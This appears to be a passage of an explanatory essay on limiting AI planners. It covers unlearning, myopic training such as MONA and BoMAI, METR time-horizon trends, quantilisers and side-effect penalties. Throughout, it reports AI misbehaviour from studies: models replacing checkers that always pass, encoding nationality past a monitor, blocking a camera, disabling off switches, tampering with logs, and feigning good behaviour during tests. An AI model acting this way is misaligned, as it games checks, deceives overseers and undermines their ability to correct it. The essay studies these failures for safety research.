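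Slow relearning doesn't prove that a skill is gone, though. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that the longer networks trained without the deleted grammar rules, the longer they took to relearn them. For the simplest rules, relearning took longer than learning from nothing, because the network first had to undo the suppression. In a relearning test for planning, a suppressed planner could therefore take at least as long to recover the skill as a system that had never learned to plan would take to acquire it.

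### Has anyone removed planning itself?

The studies here removed knowledge of biology and medicine, a language, or narrow skills like the odd-or-even problems. None of them removed planning or isolated it in one part of a network.

The closest result comes from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, in which Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on an arithmetic game where it also returned the code that checked its answer. The model could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed. The researchers added two sets of neurons to the model, and whenever a monitor detected this kind of cheating, training changed only one of the sets. Before they deleted that set, the model cheated this way in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it hardly cheated, even in ways the monitor couldn't detect, and it was still about 16 percentage points better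 at the honest version of the game than before training.

So engineers can sometimes isolate facts and also a way of getting results. But Ward and colleagues isolated behaviour that mostly developed after they had added the new neurons, whereas a general model can already plan before they are added. Monitoring for planning would also be harder, because the monitor would have to detect planning about anything except operating theatres, including kinds nobody had thought of.

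Data filtering has a similar problem. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts because these come from a small share of documents, and that it fails for broad tendencies such as toxicity. Planning is probably more like the broad tendencies. Recipes, novels and work emails all show people choosing actions for their results, so a filter that removed every example of planning would leave very little text.

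Filtering out facts can still limit what a planner can achieve, but only while the facts stay missing, as with the missing ward manager. The filtered biology models could use a passage they were given. Those questions required only reading comprehension, though, so the result doesn't show that a model could build a good plan from newly supplied facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that another method, *circuit breaking*, made it harder for the model to use supplied facts by disrupting its internal processing of the subject. But no defence they tested held up against retraining combined with a helpful passage.

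Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a general model's skill comes from many specialised circuits or from one unified algorithm, and all these methods depend on the answer. Engineers should be able to transfer the relevant circuits into a strong narrow system if the skill is made up of specialised ones, but a narrow system may struggle to match a general one if the skill comes from a single algorithm. In that case, whatever makes a theatre scheduler good at scheduling theatres might also make it good at finance, and pruning could not then remove one skill without the other.

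Researchers could test this with gradient routing. They could train a network to schedule both theatres and airline crews, letting the airline problems change only a reserved set of components. They would then delete those components and give the network a complete description of the airline's rules. If it still planned well for the airline, the deletion would have removed facts about airlines but not the planning skill. If it planned badly, and relearned airline scheduling no faster than a network trained only on theatres could learn it, that would be much better evidence that planning skill can be confined to a single domain.

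## Can a planner be limited to a short horizon?

Developers could limit how far ahead a planner looks, rather than remove its knowledge or skills. It would then have no reason to make long plans, even if it could.

Reinforcement learning has a standard setting for this, the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $k$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^k$ of its full value. Suppose the scheduler can give up 20 operations today to install equipment that allows one extra operation on every later day. The later gains add up to

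$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the later gains are worth 99, so the scheduler accepts the initial loss of 20, but with a factor of 0.9 they are worth only 9, so it doesn't. The decision changes at a factor of about 0.952.

Researchers often summarize the discount factor $\gamma$ as an *effective horizon* of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$. The length of this horizon in real time depends on how often the system acts. A hundred steps last under two hours for a scheduler that acts every minute and more than three months for one that acts once a day.

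Discounting also never reduces a distant reward to zero. Even with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of a million that arrives after 100 steps is worth about 27 now, so the scheduler should still give up 20 now to get it. This is a weakness because the long plans that worry people most are those with enormous rewards. A hard cut-off, after which rewards count for nothing, doesn't have this problem.

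### Goals, episodes and abilities

People use "short horizon" for several properties that need not go together:

| What is short | In the theatre scheduler | What could still be long |
|---|---|---|
| The objective | Only today's results affect its choices | It may be able to plan for years |
| The training episodes | Every simulated day ends in a reset | It may apply what it learned over longer periods |
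| The ability | Its plans fall apart after a day | More memory or training may extend them |

The scheduler is strictly confined to a short horizon only if it is unable to plan further ahead. If it has that ability but its objective covers only a short period, it has no reason to form a longer plan, which may be good enough until somebody changes the objective.

*Myopic training* rewards an action only for its immediate or near-term results, but it can produce a system whose abilities extend much further. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of language models, which learn by predicting the next token yet write coherent paragraphs. An agent that optimizes only for its next step may also have a detailed world model, although nobody could recover that model from the agent's choices.

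### The agent behind the door

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent whose objective ends when a door opens.

1. A computer with no outside connection runs the agent in a sealed room, where a human operator sits with it.
2. The agent prints text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
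3. The episode lasts for a fixed number of these exchanges. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining exchange earns zero.
4. The agent chooses its text to get as much reward as possible in the current episode, and gives no weight to later ones.

The agent can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves. By then its rewards for the episode are final, so gaining power outside wouldn't increase them. Cohen and colleagues put no limit on the agent's ability to plan. They argue that it would keep doing its task even if it were omniscient and knew how to seize control of its reward.

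This works only if the agent's world model matches this setup. The agent learns its model from experience, and two different models could fit that experience equally well. In one, the reward is the number the operator enters, while in the other it is the number stored in the computer, which someone could alter after the door opens. An agent with the second model might try to trick the operator into starting a process that later changes the stored number.

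So the design favours world models that need little memory during an episode. If a model uses $\ell$ memory cells to predict what happens within an episode, its starting weight is proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, ten extra cells reduce the weight about a thousandfold. Keeping track of the outside world during an episode should take more cells than keeping track of the room alone. A model can instead leave the outside world frozen during the episode and update it afterwards, when memory use doesn't affect the weight.

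The proof rests on two assumptions:

- The agent's list of possible world models includes the true one. Its list of possible strategies for the human mentor, who takes over some episodes while it is learning, also includes the true one.
- Any sufficiently accurate world model in which the agent's rewards depend on its effects outside needs more memory than the true model.

Given these, Cohen and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless world models approaches one. They prove separately that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that it hands over to the mentor less and less often.

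"Eventually" could be a very long time, and the theorem doesn't cover what the agent does before then. For that period there is only an informal but sensible argument that the agent should learn that an open door ends its rewards well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The evidence for the second assumption is thin: among programs that performed above the median on a public set of test environments, memory use rose with the size of the environment.

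Nobody could run BoMAI as specified, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with a huge number of alternatives. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, a 2021 version of the work, compares BoMAI to minimax, the exhaustive method for playing chess perfectly. Minimax is impractical too, but it led to practical chess programs.

The box also has a drawback that better computers wouldn't remove. The operator has to give the reward inside the room, so they would have to score a theatre list before the first patient arrived. The agent therefore learns to produce lists that convince the operator, and these are good only if the operator is a good judge. Cohen and colleagues accept this, and expect people to find the faults later and send in better-informed operators. They think this is safe because the agent isn't trying to gain power in the meantime.

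An agent indifferent to the outside world also has no reason to avoid harming it, so it might threaten the operator with a disaster outside unless it gets full reward. The proposed answer is that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. This works against an open threat, but it wouldn't help an operator who carries out a plan without recognising that it is harmful.

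### Approval in place of results

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, applies a similar idea to systems that people can train in practice. It targets *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Multi-step reward hacking is especially hard to spot because each step may look harmless alone.

Suppose the theatre scheduler first writes the criteria for a good list, then draws up a list that another program grades by those criteria. Lax criteria look slightly worse to an expert but make it trivial to draw up a list that scores well.

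| Criteria | Expert's approval of the criteria | Later grade for the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Lax | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the later grade, so the scheduler learns to write lax criteria. MONA scores the first step only by the expert's approval, which is 0.8 for strict criteria and 0.7 for lax ones, so the scheduler learns to write strict criteria. The approval can still reflect the distant future, because the expert judges how useful the step will be for the rest of the job. But the expert makes that judgment without seeing what actually happened. The foresight then comes from the expert, and the scheduler gains nothing from a long plan whose purpose the expert can't see.

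Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, which resembles the example above, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

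In the second, the same model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality detected almost none of this. The MONA model scored about as well as anyone could without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its performance.

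These two tasks had only two steps each. The third was a small grid in which an agent pushes blocks into a hole in view of a camera. The agent is meant to push in one block, which ends the episode, but it can earn more reward by first blocking the camera's view with one block and then pushing both in. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the training counted. An agent trained with a horizon of one step pushed in one block as intended, and longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. But when the researchers added noise to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. How well a short horizon works therefore depends on the quality of the judgement that replaces the agent's own foresight.

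That judgement must not depend on results. In one loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what a frozen copy of the decision-maker did with each summary. The model was still myopic, but it again learned to pass on nationality without the monitor noticing. This restriction is awkward for a hospital, because the obvious way to judge a schedule is to see how the day went.

MONA could greatly reduce performance. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, helped by its thirty-seventh move... in the second game, which experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because an overseer wouldn't have approved it. They still expect MONA could produce superhuman systems, since people can recognise many good plans they couldn't have devised. In early 2025 they thought MONA was probably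 unnecessary for the systems of the time, and recommended better monitoring first.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as code that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers. Developers must keep each step small enough to judge, which gets harder as systems become able to do more in one step.

MONA removes a reason to make long plans that people can't follow, but it leaves the ability to make them in place. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent may understand such plans perfectly well. If a model already has long-term aims from an earlier stage of training, myopic training won't necessarily remove them.

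### Would an agent trained on days fall apart after weeks?

In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that the planning ability itself might be limited to a short horizon. They considered an agent trained to do scientific experiments over a few hours or days. It might be excellent at understanding the data, yet lose track of what it was doing if someone ran it for a month, as GPT-3 lost coherence over a long text. Ngo's explanation was that long-term memory is a specific skill, which an agent doesn't practice if its training never rewards a long attention span.

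Yudkowsky agreed that developers should limit a system's attention window, meaning how much of the past it can take in at once, to what the job requires. But he thought that this and several other precautions were inadequate even together. One reason the limit could fail is that present information may contain traces of past events. For example, a theatre scheduler that sees only today's records still sees a waiting list that its own decisions last month helped to shape, and it can leave itself notes if it can write in the calendar.

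He also mentioned Transformer-XL, a language model from 2019. He recalled that it was trained with a window of about 380 tokens but could use about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a factor of ten. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised by a factor of a hundred either, while Ngo would be "a little surprised" but assumed it would happen eventually. If an agent trained on single days extended its horizon by those factors, it could plan over ten days or more than three months.

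Later researchers tried to design models for this sort of stretching. In *Train Short, Test Long* (2021), Press, Smith and Lewis changed how a language model accounts for the distance between words. After training on passages of 1,024 tokens, their model predicted text in 2,048-token passages as accurately as a standard model trained on passages of the longer length.

So an attention window isn't much of a barrier. But these experiments measured how well a model predicts text, which is much easier than carrying out a plan. A model could use a document ten times as long as any in its training well and still be unable to recover when a month-long project goes wrong. To test Ngo's suggestion properly, researchers would need to train agents only on short episodes, give them a long job, and measure how quickly they learn to handle it.

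### Tasks that take people a week

METR's measurements give the best picture of how long a task current systems can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon on software tasks of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete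 doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working month in a little over seven months.

The trend is more trustworthy than the individual figures. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR's tests at the time had few tasks of that length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Increasing the horizon by the same factor may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is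 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Task length differs from planning horizon, though METR's choice of tasks brings them closer together. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent has to maintain a plan to complete such a task. But agents usually work several times faster than people, so completing a task that takes a person a week doesn't show that an agent would stay coherent through a week of its own running time. It also doesn't show whether the agent considers what its work will lead to next year.

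In 2021, an agent that could stay on track through a task that takes a person a week was hypothetical. Such agents now exist, but they don't refute Ngo's suggestion, which was about agents that had never practised long tasks, because AI companies have been training theirs on longer ones. They do show that short horizons were a temporary limitation of the technology, so anyone who wants a system with a short horizon will have to limit it deliberately.

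The differences between domains are more encouraging for confinement. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons outside software, but the horizons themselves differed greatly, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If one general skill of staying on course limited performance in every domain, the horizons should be more alike. Models often seem to fail at longer tasks because they lack skill in the domain.

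Models are particularly weak where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none of six models met the standard the group expects of an employee. Reinforcement learning works best when results come quickly and a program can check them. Decisions whose results take five years to appear meet neither condition, so models' long-range judgement may lag behind the length of tasks they can complete.

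### Could short-horizon AI compete?

Limiting an AI's planning horizon is of little practical use if everyone who accepts the limit loses to those who don't. In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that people who made long-term decisions themselves, with help from short-horizon AI, could compete with an AI that had long-term goals. The further ahead one looks, the more the outcome depends on things nobody can predict, so extra intelligence should bring diminishing returns, and AI should have its biggest advantage in short, well-defined jobs. As evidence that long-term planning depends less on raw intelligence, they noted that chief executives don't have the very highest IQs.

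Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed that short, well-scoped decisions would tend to be AI's comparative advantage. He also thought that deliberately focusing on narrow systems could significantly delay when alignment problems become fatal, though not indefinitely. But he considered the point about chief executives the weakest in the essay, because they are usually quite clever as well as needing enormous experience, and companies pay them so much that their ability presumably matters.

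His most important objection was that long-term goals could arise even if nobody wanted them. It goes like this:

1. A company trains an AI to write software and rewards it for results in the first hour after release, because judging the code on paper works less well.
2. The AI learns that it can also get good results by hiding complaints or altering the logs.
3. The company discovers some of this weeks later, and trains the AI on those cases as examples of what not to do.
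4. The AI learns either to stop tampering, or to tamper only in ways that nobody will discover later.

In the second case, the AI now cares about what happens weeks ahead, although its makers only wanted good software. Each time they catch a problem on a longer timescale and train it away, they may lengthen the AI's horizon again. Christiano guessed there was about a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

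One participant replied that tampering would sometimes be discovered and cost companies money, so they would have good reason to deal with it properly, as they do with dishonest accounting. Another expected companies to settle for whatever made the visible symptoms disappear, and compared this to the overuse of antibiotics. MONA would block the first step in Christiano's chain, since it rewards code for how good it looks to an expert. But Christiano expected companies to abandon that method because they learn more by running the code.

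Another commenter argued that nearly everyone might choose to train for long horizons even if the advantage were worth only 50% more computing power. If companies build whatever is easiest at each moment, the commenter added, horizons will gradually lengthen without anyone deciding that they should. The commenter suggested that researchers pick a long-horizon task and practise solving it using only systems trained on shorter horizons. Barak answered that training gets harder and needs more tricks as the horizon grows, so the economical length might stay far too short for planning a world takeover.

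Four years later, the horizon has crept up to a week of software work, well beyond what most people in 2022 would have called a short task. Practice at long office jobs has even improved a model's software engineering. Barak and Edelman can fairly answer that these are mostly well-defined tasks with checkable results, where they expected AI to excel, and that their argument predicts the models' poor performance on open-ended judgement. A week is also far shorter than the years that running a company or a government requires. Their case depends on that gap persisting, and so far the measured trend shows no sign of levelling off.

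### Restricting long-term planners by law

If competition rewards longer horizons, individual developers can't be relied on to keep them short. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen, who had led the work on the boxed agent, and four colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed that governments intervene. Their concern was *long-term planning agents*, systems designed to prefer plans they expect to serve a given goal better over a long period. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind, if trained by reinforcement learning, would have a strong incentive to take control of its own reward and stop people from withholding it.

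Cohen and his colleagues argued that safety tests, which regulators would normally ask for, can't establish whether the most capable agents are safe. An agent that realises it is being tested has a reason to behave well until the test is over, and a test that gave it a real chance to escape human control would be too dangerous to run. They therefore proposed laws that would forbid developers to build such agents beyond a certain level of capability and would control the resources needed to make them.

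A rule about what a system is *designed* to do is practical to check, because an inspector can read the length of the training episodes and the discount factor from the developer's code. The rule would have to specify the horizon in hours or days, since a discount factor of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of ten steps, which is ten minutes if each step lasts a minute and ten months if each step lasts a month. It would also have to cover general models that nobody designed as long-term planners. A user can ask a language model for a five-year plan to bankrupt a rival clinic, then connect it to a program that reminds it of the plan every morning. This could happen even if no training run had a long horizon, so the inspector would find no sign of long-term planning in the training code.

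## Can a planner be made to pursue only limited outcomes?

A planner that gives no weight to anything after midnight can still do something drastic before then. The theatre scheduler might cancel every outpatient clinic this afternoon to free up nurses for one more hip replacement today. Several proposals therefore limit how large an outcome a planner aims at, or how hard it tries. These limits mostly leave its ability to plan intact, so how well they confine it depends on how easily someone could remove them and whether the planner could get round them.

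### Good enough

A *satisficer* accepts any plan that meets a threshold. If the threshold is 55 patients, the scheduler can stop at the first list that includes 55, because adding another patient would not make the list more acceptable.

Drastic plans also meet the threshold. Cancelling the outpatient clinics gets 55 patients treated, and the rule doesn't favour a modest list over that plan, so the scheduler picks whichever acceptable plan its search finds first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) mentions a worse possibility. A satisficer might build a maximiser to do the job, because maximising is a very effective way to meet a threshold.

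### Choosing among plans that people might make

The announcement was for work by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, who proposed the *quantiliser* as a safer kind of satisficer. It starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as the lists human schedulers would write, each weighted by how likely they are to write it. The quantiliser ranks these plans by its own goal and picks one at random from the best fraction $q$, which is the top 1% when $q = 0.01$. Because human schedulers hardly ever build a maximiser to do their work, a quantiliser would hardly ever do so either.

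Suppose $D(a)$ is the probability of plan $a$ in the trusted distribution, and $c(a)$ is a cost that the quantiliser's goal leaves out, such as exhausted nurses. The quantiliser discards every plan outside the top fraction and scales up the rest so that their probabilities add to one. That multiplies each probability by at most $1/q$, so the chance $Q(a)$ that it picks plan $a$ satisfies

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

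If no plan has a negative hidden cost, multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all plans gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times what it would be with the human schedulers, however badly the designers specified the goal. With $q = 0.01$, if the schedulers' lists do an average of £40 of hidden damage a day, the quantiliser's do an average of at most £4,000. If people would write a disastrous list one time in a million, the quantiliser picks it at most one time in ten thousand.

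The same arithmetic limits how often the quantiliser picks good plans. If people would write the only list that clears the hospital's backlog one time in a million, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ picks it at most one time in ten thousand. Picking it reliably would take a $q$ of about one in a million, and the bound would then allow up to a million times the expected harm from a list written by people. In Hubinger's toy model, where each bit of selection halves the set of candidates, $q = 0.01$ applies about 6.6 bits and the rare list needs about 20.

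The guarantee also fails if plans have hidden *benefits*. Suppose 99 human lists in 100 leave an hour free for emergencies, which is worth 1 each time, and the hundredth leaves no gap and does damage of 99. The average hidden damage is zero, so the guaranteed limit of a hundred times that average is also zero. But lists without a gap treat the most patients, so a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ picks one every day and does damage of 99. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a version of the bound that allows for hidden benefits of limited size, and in this example that bound is exactly 99. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only copying people outright has any guarantee.

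Quantilisers also do badly in repeated decisions, according to MIRI. If the scheduler makes ten choices in a row and quantilises each one separately with $q = 0.01$, it can be up to $100^{10}$ times as likely as a person to produce a particular sequence. This gives almost no protection against a disaster that takes ten slightly unusual choices. Quantilising the whole sequence at once with the same $q$ brings the limit back down to 100 times, but requires a trusted distribution over whole sequences.

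Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a system trained to maximise that reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers did better than maximisers on the designer's real goal in all three tasks. But in two of them, including the only one with a theoretical guarantee, a system that imitated people did somewhat better than the quantilisers. In the hopping robot task, quantilisers clearly outperformed imitation at $q = 0.01$.

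A proponent of risk-averse AI, commenting on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, called training a quantiliser an open problem. A rough substitute is to draw 100 lists from a model that imitates human schedulers and keep the best. Any list is then at most 100 times as likely to be chosen as it was to come up in a single draw, which is the same bound as for a quantiliser that picks from the top 1% of lists. But this method needs a model that imitates people well, and reinforcement learning moves a language model away from imitating people.

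This sampling version partly confines the planner. Finding a one-in-a-million plan takes about a million samples, so making the planner much stronger requires much more computing. The planner is still broad, because someone could rank the same 100 lists by a different goal, such as how much they would annoy one surgeon. If developers instead attach a quantiliser to an already powerful planner, the protection depends on one number that anyone with access to the code can change.

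### Penalising side effects

Designers can also let the planner pursue its goal fully but charge it for disturbing everything else. The difficulty is that they can't list everything else. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which uses randomly generated goals as a stand-in for the list. Breaking a machine makes it harder to achieve many different goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified. AUP replaces the reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ with

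$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could achieve random goal $i$ after taking action $a$, $\varnothing$ is doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives an example with three random goals and $\lambda = 0.67$, the value used in the experiments.

| Action | Reward | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Total change | Reward after penalty |
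|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap two patients | 0.30 | 10 | 7 | 12 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Take over the equipment budget | 0.50 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 18 | 0.10 |

The penalty makes the scheduler swap the patients instead of taking over the budget. The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that gains power over its surroundings may become harder to correct.

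Turner and colleagues tested AUP with 30 random goals in five small grid worlds, each designed to make one particular mistake likely. The table shows which agents avoided the mistake in each world.

| Mistake | Ordinary agent | AUP, comparing one step | AUP, comparing several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bumping into a person | No | Yes | Yes |
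| Disabling its own off switch | No | No | Yes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These are good results for goals chosen at random, and as few as five random goals were enough in one of the worlds. But the experiments also revealed several ways for the penalty to fail:

- *Delayed effects.* An agent that does nothing now can still disable its off switch on the next step, so a one-step comparison finds almost no difference between the two. In a simplified case with the discount factor from the experiments, the penalty is 1 when it should be 250. Comparing several steps fixes this if the comparison extends far enough to cover the effect.
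- *The wrong comparison.* One variant compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. That agent rescued the vase, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the conveyor belt to break. Another variant compared the world with its starting state, and blocked the pallet to keep things as they were.
- *Counting only losses.* An agent that avoids being switched off loses no abilities, so a penalty on losses alone let it disable the switch.
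- *Too strong a penalty.* With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never finished its task.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of living cells grow and die around the agent. They used a single automatically generated goal in the penalty and measured how much the agent disturbed green cells unrelated to its task. On one task AUP earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of its side effects, but on another it removed only about a quarter of the side effects. On two of the four tasks, a crude penalty for changing anything prevented more damage than AUP but earned a lower reward. As the researchers raised AUP's penalty, the agent eventually stopped moving.

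AUP does not narrow the planner's abilities and may broaden them. To calculate the penalty, the agent has to learn how well it could achieve many auxiliary goals, which in these experiments meant learning which actions would achieve them. If someone set $\lambda$ to zero and replaced the reward with one of those goals, the agent would already know how to pursue it.

### A penalty for a language-model agent

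Learning dozens of extra goals would be impractical for an agent that works in ordinary language. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces the random goals with scores from several weaker models. The penalty for each action the agent considers measures how far the models' scores for it differ from their scores for a cautious default.

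They also removed the need to guess $\lambda$. After each step, their method changes it by

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the harm observed at that step, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the operator will tolerate, and $\eta$ is the step size. With a tolerated rate of 10% and a step size of 0.1, one violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01. They prove that the long-run rate of harm then settles at or below the target, provided the default is always harmless and a large enough penalty always makes the agent choose it.

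The test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which the player can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available choices, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 watched for harm, dishonesty and similar faults. These are the averages over ten runs of one game:

| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
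| 15% tolerated | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% tolerated | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% tolerated | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the most cautious choice | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest setting cut violations by about 40% without reducing reward, but the strictest lost most of the extra reward the agent gained by not always playing safe. Sonnet also judged which choices counted as violations, so the violation rates are only as reliable as its judgement.

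The method is awkward for confinement because it loosens the limit on an agent that behaves well for a long time. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. A scheduler that does one terrible thing in ten thousand steps would meet any of the targets in the table. The underlying agent is also the same at every setting, and its violation rate returns to 21.5% when $\lambda$ is zero.

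### One job, with limited effort

Yudkowsky's proposal limits the tasks the AI is given. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a general AI that carries out a series of human orders, each a bounded task, such as fitting today's list into today's theatres. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie, in contrast to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own authority. A genie can ask its user what an order means before it starts or while it works. For example, the theatre scheduler can ask whether "today's list" includes emergencies before it cancels any.

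Giving a planner a limited goal isn't enough to limit the whole system. As Arbital points out, some process inside the system might still try to improve something, such as memory efficiency, as far as possible. The scheduler's goal might be only to fit in today's patients, but it could contain a forecasting routine that keeps refining its estimate of how long each operation will take, using any amount of data and computing. A penalty for side effects can cause the same problem, since a planner might go to extreme lengths to make its effects as small as possible. Yudkowsky therefore wants every part of the system to optimise mildly, doing only a limited amount, but how to achieve this remains an open problem.

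Arbital classes this as a hybrid of alignment and limitation, because it requires an AI that *wants* or tries to do only a limited amount. The scheduler would keep whatever ability it has to plan for a larger outcome, and a careless user could give it a larger order.

### Instructions in place of long-term goals

Yudkowsky doubts anyone will manage to build such a system with current methods. He and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training produces strange, inhuman drives, and that a superintelligence acting on them would leave a world without anything people value. Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic, replied in an essay that their argument puts too much weight on long-term goals. He accepts that pursuing a slightly wrong long-term goal extremely hard would be disastrous. But he thinks useful AI needs to follow instructions and reject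 certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, rather than have long-term goals that are safe to optimise extremely hard.

The most important principles of Carlsmith's AI would govern its actions rather than give it outcomes to bring about. An honest AI of this kind refuses to tell a lie now even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. He expects small errors to matter less in such a principle than in a long-term goal. By analogy, a program with a rather odd concept of a cat can still recognise cats in unfamiliar photographs, but the oddities would matter much more if it had to create the most cat-like image possible.

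He concedes that people will want some AIs to pursue outcomes over several years. But companies have little reason to want an AI that cares about the whole future of the universe, and an AI that follows instructions would pursue a ten-year target only because someone told it to.

The strongest reply, which Carlsmith himself discusses, is the problem of the *nearest unblocked neighbour*. Suppose a hospital group tells an AI to raise profits over ten years without lying or breaking the law. The AI might buy the buildings that rival clinics rent and let the leases run out. If the group forbids that, a capable planner looks for the next most effective plan that the rules allow. The problem would remain even if the AI followed human moral rules perfectly, because some routes to power may break none of them. The rules must also carry enough weight that a large gain doesn't override them, but not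 so much that the AI becomes too cautious to be useful.

Carlsmith answers that this objection is most serious when an AI has a huge number of easy ways to take over. If people restrict its options, the risk of failure and a moderate reluctance to break the rules may together outweigh whatever it would gain by trying. He is mainly interested in AIs of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research, and he thinks a lot would be possible if they followed instructions about as reliably as current chatbots.

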